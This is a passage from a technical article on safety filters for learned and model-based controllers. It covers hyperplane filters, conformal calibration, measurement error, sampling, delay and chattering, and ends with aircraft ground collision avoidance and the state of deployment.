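| barrier filter, k = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

In the walking task, FAITH had about two unsafe episodes. The robot always started at rest outside the zones, where standing still would have been safe, so these failures came from the controller. When pushed, the robot often let itself fall away from the zone, which explains the low return. FAITH's lead over the best barrier filter in this task is small enough to be due to chance. The same policies also ran on a real humanoid, but only as a demonstration without statistics.

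### A filter that chooses a hyperplane

FAITH's critic learns partly from violations in the simulator. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that tries to avoid violations while exploring a system that has no simulator. It starts from a definition of failure and initial recordings, then repeats four steps.

1. Seven neural networks learn to predict the next state. Where their predictions disagree too much, the program treats the model as unreliable.
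2. A filter policy trains entirely inside this model. For each state it chooses a hyperplane, a flat boundary that divides the possible inputs into an admitted and a rejected side.
3. A control policy trains in the model and on the real system, with the filter projecting each proposal onto the admitted side.
4. The new recordings improve the model. This enlarges the region where it is reliable, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

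With every input scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the filter policy outputs a vector z whose length is between 0 and 1. The filter then admits the inputs with w·u ≥ β, where

w = z/‖z‖

β = (2‖z‖ − 1)(|w₁| + … + |wₘ|)

The direction of z determines which side is safe, and its length determines how much the filter rejects. For a single input, z = 0.3 admits inputs of −0.4 and above, and z = −0.3 admits inputs up to 0.4. Each hyperplane that crosses the input range corresponds to exactly one z. If the network instead outputs w and β directly, many pairs describe the same boundary, and others describe boundaries outside the input range. Eisele and colleagues found that this version did not learn a reliable filter.

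The filter policy earns a reward of 1 for each simulated step that is safe and in the reliable region. A step that is unsafe or outside that region ends the run with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for the experiments' discount factor of γ = 0.99. The training objective also subtracts a multiple of ‖z‖ so that the filter rejects no more than it has to.

A single hyperplane cannot represent every safe range. In the worked example at x = 3, the safe inputs run from −3.917 to −2.375. If the actuator can deliver −5 to 5, a single threshold anywhere in the actuator's range allows either −5 or 5, and both are unsafe.

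Eisele and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, with 10 runs each. In the first, a cart balancing a pole had to reach position 4.1 on a track ending at 4.8, without tilting the pole more than about 24 degrees. The method failed at most once per run and achieved the highest return of the safe learning methods. The second simulation used a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six inputs, with limits on its height and tilt. Here the method's return matched that of PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that learns a penalty for violations. On both tasks, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three comparison methods. One of those, a model-based learner with no safety mechanism, achieved higher returns.

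These counts exclude the initial recordings, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. Eisele and colleagues collected them without safety constraints, using a basic controller with added random inputs. The comparison is fair because the other methods also had that many uncounted steps, but on a real machine someone would still have to collect the initial data safely.

### Errors where data are missing

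A filter built on an uncertainty set can keep its guarantee in states the system has never visited. The parameters a and b are the same in every state, so measurements near x = 1 also narrow the prediction at x = 3. A neural network has no such rule connecting states. Its output at x = 3 depends mostly on data from similar states, and without such data it can be badly wrong. The guarantee of a filter that relies on a neural network therefore holds only up to learning error. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, expect a learned safety value to be less accurate in states that are rare in the training data.

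A safety policy trained inside a learned model can also exploit the model's false predictions for unfamiliar inputs and so overestimate safety, as *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes. FAITH reduces a related problem by letting the backup actor take control during some training runs, which gives the critic data on the inputs the actor would choose. Without these runs, the share of safe episodes in the line test fell from 100% to an average of 84%.

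The critic's training target adds another error because it discounts later harm. Suppose a violation with harm 0.5 is unavoidable and h stays at −1 until then. With a discount factor of 0.99, even a perfectly trained critic would rate the situation as safe if the violation is more than 40 steps away.

Dyna-SAuR penalises its filter for entering regions where the networks' predictions disagree. Eisele and colleagues checked the predictions for the cart against the true next state. Every tested case that the program classed as reliable had an error below 0.01. The check covered two slices of the four-dimensional state space in one training run.

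Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (*When World Models Lie*, 2026) trained a model of a car from images, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. A measure of disagreement between networks stayed low everywhere, and the filter that relied on it let the car crash. Dyna-SAuR uses a different measure and would retrain on data from the zone, but only after the car had driven there.

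### What margins and calibration restore

If the critic's error never exceeds ε, every input that meets the safety condition with a margin of δ = ε is safe. But nobody knows ε for a neural network, and a large margin can leave no acceptable input at the next state.

*Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) obtains an error bound from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a standard deviation with each prediction. The filter adds a multiple of this standard deviation to the predicted danger before it accepts an input. The paper proves that, with high probability, a safe input always exists, assuming noise-free measurements, a known limit on how fast the dynamics vary, and data on a fine grid covering the whole state space. As with the backward recursion, such a grid is impractical for the walker's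 17 variables.

Conformal calibration makes no assumption about the form of the error. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) apply it to filters that refuse an action when its danger score reaches a threshold. They score unsafe actions not used in training and set the threshold at one of the lowest scores. With 598 unsafe actions and a permitted error rate of 2%, the threshold is the 11th lowest score. A new unsafe action then has at most a 2% chance of being accepted, however poorly the network scores danger.

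The new action must come from the same distribution as the calibration actions, and the backup controller must be able to recover whenever the filter rejects an action. Mootz and colleagues calibrated with random actions and left a planner's actions for future work. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) calibrates on whole trajectories, but its result holds only for trajectories that the same switching policy generates. A controller that keeps learning changes the distribution of its actions, whereas the interval formulas give a safe input for any proposed action.

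Stricter calibration also makes filters refuse more safe actions. In a simulated maze where a ball had to avoid walls and a block, three filters calibrated to accept at most 2% of unsafe actions refused 16 to 32% of safe ones. When calibrated to 0.2%, they refused 28 to 67%. The bound is an average over all hazards, so the error rate for a single hazard can be much higher. One filter accepted 1.8% of unsafe actions overall but 15.3% of those that were unsafe because of the block, since its compressed version of the camera image left out the block.

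Successive states of one run do not meet the distribution assumption, so Huriot and colleagues adjust the threshold during operation. After each step, they update the permitted error rate by

α(t+1) = α(t) + η(α − e(t))

where α is the target rate, η is a step size, and e(t) is 1 if the last safety estimate was too optimistic and 0 otherwise. Repeated errors make the filter stricter. For any sequence of data, the long-run share of errors approaches α. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.05, it is at most 21.7% over 1,000 steps.

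This bound applies to errors relative to the learned safety value, not to collisions. In a simulated driving task with α = 0.1, the learned value was unsafe in 20 of every 1,000 steps with the method, compared with 140 with a fixed threshold. The car also reached fewer goals, 0.8 per run instead of 1.16. Cao and Bansal measure the error by comparing the model's predictions with what the camera then shows, which revealed the slippery zone in time to avoid the crash. Their guarantee also limits how often errors exceed the allowance, so a single error above it could still cause a collision.

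### When the bounds are missing or too wide

The argument for learned filters is that a bounded model may not be available. A linear model of a humanoid with 29 joints has about 70 state variables, which are the position and velocity of each joint and of the body. By the earlier count, its matrices have 6,930 entries, and these change whenever a foot touches the ground. An engineer is unlikely to have a trustworthy range for every entry.

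Guessing wide ranges may not help, because a bound that is too large can leave the filter's optimisation without a solution, according to *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Dynamic Robotics* (2020). In the scalar example, doubling the width of both ranges, to 0.7 to 1.5 for a and 0.6 to 1.4 for b, lowers the threshold from 4.76 to 2.38, so no input is admissible at x = 3.

Learning the parameters during operation may come too late, because the margins are largest at the start. The theorem in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) assumes that an admissible input exists.

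Like neural networks, uncertainty sets built from data work poorly far from that data. In *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty* (2020), the set is small near states recorded with varied inputs but can become very large far from them. If its assumptions hold, a filter with a very large set finds no admissible input and can report this, while a neural network may return an unsafe input with a good safety score.

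A rough model without proven bounds can still be useful. The barrier filter in the humanoid test ignored the robot's legs and kept a 40 cm radius around its body. With k = 0.1, the filter was as safe as FAITH in the walking task, but its return was about 8% lower.

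## What can void the guarantee in operation

Sensor error, computation delay, or actuator error can send the system outside its limits, even if the uncertainty set contains the true parameters. The engineer can often restore the guarantee by allowing for these errors and delays, but this leaves fewer admissible inputs.

### Measurement error

Suppose a sensor reports y and the true state lies anywhere between y − e and y + e. An input is then admissible only if it is safe for every state in that range. If a is positive, the largest a x comes from the largest possible state and the smallest from the smallest. The filter therefore calculates the upper bound u_max at y + e and the lower bound u_min at y − e. When both of these states are positive, the margins become

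m_U = D_U − a_hi y − a_hi e

m_L = D_L − a_lo y + a_lo e

In the worked example, a lies between 0.9 and 1.3, b between 0.8 and 1.2, and the limits are ±2. At a reading of 3, the largest admissible input is −2.375 if the reading is exact and −2.538 if e = 0.1. If a filter treated the reading as exact and applied −2.375 when the state was really 3.1, the expected next state could reach 2.13, above the limit of 2.

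A measurement error matters more when the input has little effect, because the filter divides the error by b_lo. In the heated room with b between 0.10 and 0.18, a thermometer error of half a degree raises the smallest safe power from 4.3 to 8.3 kW. The bound e also has to cover lasting errors that averaging many readings does not remove, such as those from a thermometer too close to a radiator.

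A filter that learns must also account for the measurement error bound e when it rules out parameters. Set-membership identification discards a parameter pair if the disturbance it implies exceeds w_max. With noisy readings, this threshold must rise to w_max + (1 + a_hi)e, or the filter may discard the true pair.

### Actuators that deliver something else

If the input the actuator delivers can differ from the commanded one by up to f, the admissible interval shrinks by f at each end. *Applied Safety Critical Control* (Gurriet, 2020) gives two common causes of this difference. A motor's electronics need time to reach the requested torque, and cheap processors round the command.

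A loss proportional to the command has the same effect as a smaller b. If a worn actuator delivers between 80% and 100% of the filter's command, b_lo falls from 0.8 to 0.64. The table shows the effect of each imperfection at a reading of 3.

| Imperfection | Admissible inputs |
|---|---|
| none | −3.917 to −2.375 |
| state known to within 0.1 | −3.842 to −2.538 |
| input delivered to within 0.1 | −3.817 to −2.475 |
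| both of these errors | −3.742 to −2.638 |
| up to 20% of the input lost | −3.917 to −2.969 |
| up to 50% of the input lost | none |

No allowance in the filter can cover a jammed actuator, because it doesn't respond to commands. The engineer then needs a second actuator or a system that comes to rest safely on its own. Hobbs and colleagues recommend monitoring for faults as well, for example by checking that each component still sends a regular signal and that its data are within a plausible range.

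### Inputs held between samples

A digital controller keeps the input constant between updates, so the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −k h may hold at one update and fail soon afterwards.

In the continuous-time example, the state must stay below D = 2 and a is at most 1.3 per second. Suppose the nominal controller asks for the largest input the filter allows. In the worst case the state starts to rise at the rate k(D − x), and because the system is unstable, this rate grows while the input stays fixed. After a period Δt, the distance to the limit has changed by the factor

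1 − k (exp(a_hi Δt) − 1)/a_hi

The state stays below the limit only if this factor is not negative, which requires

Δt ≤ ln(1 + a_hi/k)/a_hi

The longest safe period is 0.64 s for k = 1, 0.18 s for k = 5 and 0.048 s for k = 20. A filter with a larger k intervenes later and therefore needs a faster computer.

A discrete-time filter predicts a full step ahead, so it avoids this error at the sampling times, but it does not check the path between them. A swinging load, for example, can leave its limits and return before the next sample. This cannot happen in a scalar linear system with a constant input and no disturbance, because the state moves in only one direction during a step, so the path is safe if both ends are.

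### Delay

The state changes while the system computes an input and sends it to the actuator, so the filter has to predict the state at which that input will take effect.

Suppose an input acts one full step after the measurement, the disturbance never exceeds 1, and the state is 2 while an earlier input of −1 is still to act. When the new input acts, the state may be anywhere between −0.4 and 2.8, so the filter has an estimate with an error of ±1.6 instead of an exact measurement. Using the two ends of this range as before, the input must be at most −2.05 and at least −1.23, so no input is admissible. Without the delay, every input from −3.17 to −0.75 would have been admissible. A filter that ignored the delay could apply −0.75 and send the expected state to 3.04.

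Better knowledge of the parameters helps here too. If a is between 1.05 and 1.15 and b is between 0.95 and 1.05, the interval with the delay runs from −1.95 to −0.74. The disturbance during the delay then causes most of the remaining uncertainty, and only a faster loop reduces that part.

Gurriet handles measurement error, sampling and delay with one error bound. This bound is the measurement error plus the furthest the system can travel between a measurement and the time the next input replaces the current one. The filter's condition must hold at every state within that distance of the measured state. Gruber and Althoff also account for the time their filter takes to optimise. Both approaches need an upper limit on computing time, which is harder to guarantee for an iterative solver than for two clipping formulas.

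### A vehicle with the wrong mass and a slow loop

Gurriet tested these allowances on a two-wheeled Segway, fitted with a third wheel so that it only had to roll forwards and backwards. It had to stay within 3 m of its starting point and below 3 m/s. The nominal command was full motor current throughout, which under the identified model would have carried the Segway past the limit in just over two seconds, so the filter had to intervene in every run.

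The filter changed the commanded motor current only as much as needed to keep the vehicle inside a precomputed set of positions and speeds for every mass in an assumed range. In the mass tests, it ran 800 times a second. With a range of 70 to 75 kg, it kept the empty vehicle inside the limits but failed when an extra 57 kg pushed the mass above that range. With a safe set computed for 70 to 130 kg, it succeeded with and without the load. When the filter used this second safe set on the empty vehicle, raising its assumed maximum mass from 75 to 135 kg made little difference.

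The next tests varied the update period. A safe set designed for updates every 0.01 s had to allow for errors of about 3 cm in position and 3 cm/s in speed. The vehicle stayed inside the set at that rate but left it when the period rose to 0.1 s. A set designed for 0.1 s kept the vehicle safe in every run.

These are a few runs of one vehicle on a simple course, but they isolate the cause well because Gurriet changed one assumption at a time, and the guarantee failed when that assumption no longer held.

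### Rapid switching at a limit

A filter can keep every constraint and still make the system perform badly, as with the chattering mentioned earlier. Suppose a filter switches to a backup controller when the state reaches 1.9 and returns control to the nominal controller as soon as the state is below 1.9. If the nominal controller keeps pushing the state upward, a loop with 100 updates a second may switch controllers dozens of times a second. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such switching can wear actuators and make passengers uncomfortable.

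An engineer can reduce rapid switching between the controllers by keeping the backup controller active until the state is well away from the limit. If the nominal controller raises the state by 1 per second and the backup controller makes it decay at a rate of 1, returning control to the nominal controller when the state falls to 1.5 gives one cycle every 0.64 s. The state then spends much of its time far below the limit, even if the task is best done close to it. An engineer can also blend the two inputs near the limit, which makes the filter intervene earlier.

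Clipping corrects more gradually, but it can also chatter if the loop is slow. With k = 20 and an update every 0.1 s, the factor in the sampling calculation is −1.14. As long as the nominal controller commands the largest allowed input, each update moves the state to the other side of the limit and leaves it 14% farther from the limit than before.

### Stopping short of the goal

Suppose a vehicle's control input is its velocity, its goal is 3 m behind a long wall, and its nominal controller always steers straight at the goal. As the vehicle nears the wall, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the wall and keeps the part along it. The vehicle slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the goal. There the proposed velocity points straight into the wall, so the nearest safe input is zero and the vehicle stops permanently.

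A vehicle can get stuck behind a wall even when the projection is correct at every step. To get around the wall, the vehicle would have to move away from the goal for a while, and the filter never produces this because it always picks the safe input closest to the proposed one. A round pillar is less likely to trap the vehicle, because a small sideways push is enough for it to slide around.

The parking experiments described earlier had the same difficulty with a wall, and Jun and Joa's filter solved it by switching to another manoeuvre. More generally, the nominal controller needs a planner that accounts for the obstacles. This loses some of the simplicity of a separate filter, but the safety guarantee still does not depend on the planner.

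### Losing the nominal controller's stability

A controller is stable if it brings the system back to its target after a push. A filter that constrains one quantity can prevent this for another. Take a simplified pole on a moving cart, where y is the cart's position, z is the pole's tilt and the input u is the cart's velocity:

dy/dt = u

dz/dt = z + u

The nominal controller u = y − 4z brings both y and z to zero. Starting from y = 0 and z = 0.5, the cart moves to −0.74 and comes back. With a filter that keeps the cart between −0.5 and 0.5, the difference z − y starts at 0.5 and changes at rate z, or (z − y) + y. Because y starts at zero and never falls below −0.5, the difference rises above 0.5 and then grows without bound. The pole falls over whatever the nominal controller does, even though the filter keeps the cart within its limits.

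The direct fix is to add the tilt to the constraints and compute an invariant set for both quantities. The filter would then reject this state as a starting point, or intervene before the system reached it.

Controllers with memory can have a milder form of the problem. A thermostat that adds up past temperature errors keeps adding them while the filter overrides it, and later overshoots until the sum has run down. Sending the applied input back to the controller prevents this, but the engineer has to modify the controller.

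A predictive safety filter, which plans a path back to a terminal set at every step, can also be designed to guarantee stability using Lyapunov's method. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* explains this method as finding an energy-like function that falls at every step until the system reaches its target. The objective value of the filter's own plan can serve as this function.

Let ℓ be a cost for each planned step that is zero only at the target. The plan's total cost J is the sum of these, plus a final cost that falls by at least ℓ per step under the terminal controller. After the filter has applied the first input, the rest of the plan followed by one step of the terminal controller is still a valid plan. With an exact model, it costs at most J − ℓ. The filter can therefore always meet the additional requirement

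J(t+1) ≤ J(t) − ρ ℓ(t)

where ρ is between 0 and 1. Adding this up over the run shows that the total cost of all steps is at most J(0)/ρ, so ℓ must go to zero and the state must approach the target.

ρ sets how much freedom the nominal controller has. With ρ = 0.1, the total cost of the run may be up to ten times that of the first plan. A larger ρ makes the filter override more safe proposals, including a learning controller's experiments.

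If the terminal set surrounded the goal, the requirement would also stop the vehicle from waiting at the wall forever. But the plan would have to be long enough to cover the whole detour, which takes more computation. With a persistent disturbance, this kind of argument guarantees only that the state ends up near the target.

### Ground collision avoidance in aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the F-16 student pilot in the opening example, has been in service for about twelve years. It replaces the pilot's commands, rather than clipping them, with its only recovery manoeuvre, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity.

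The computer repeatedly predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. It starts the manoeuvre when the predicted path touches the buffer and, to prevent chattering, holds it until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

The timing comes from a 1995 study in which pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

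According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system had to do no harm, not interfere and prevent collisions, in that order of priority. It therefore does not act during landing or refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off. It also does not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Switching off after a fault makes sense when a pilot can take over, but a robot without an operator needs some other safe response.

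Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures as a minimum when announcing that Israel's F-16s would also get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). That is about one aircraft a year in a fleet of several hundred. These figures count only rescues, not all activations, so they don't give the false alarm rate. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying an intact aircraft into the ground.

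Lockheed Martin describes integrating Auto GCAS into the F-35, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two of its jet types.

### How far deployment has come

The evidence for filters that make gradual corrections comes mostly from research. Hobbs and colleagues list published applications to exoskeletons, robot arms, lane keeping and the Robotarium's small robots.

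*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* describes learning-based control as practical for many real systems, including racing cars, quadrotors, power electronics and the gradual reduction of medication. These examples cover the field in general, and filters are only one of its tools. The review cites quadrotors as a case where engineers have built safety filtering into training.

Several of the review's open problems concern the assumptions above. Most of the methods it presents take the measured state as given, and it suggests designing perception, state estimation and control together. It also calls for controllers that keep learning within the memory and time limits of real hardware without losing their guarantees, and for benchmarks that measure performance, computing time and robustness. Of the 182 papers in the conference sessions it reviews, 38 came with open-source code, so other groups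 would have to rebuild most of the methods before testing them on their own machines.
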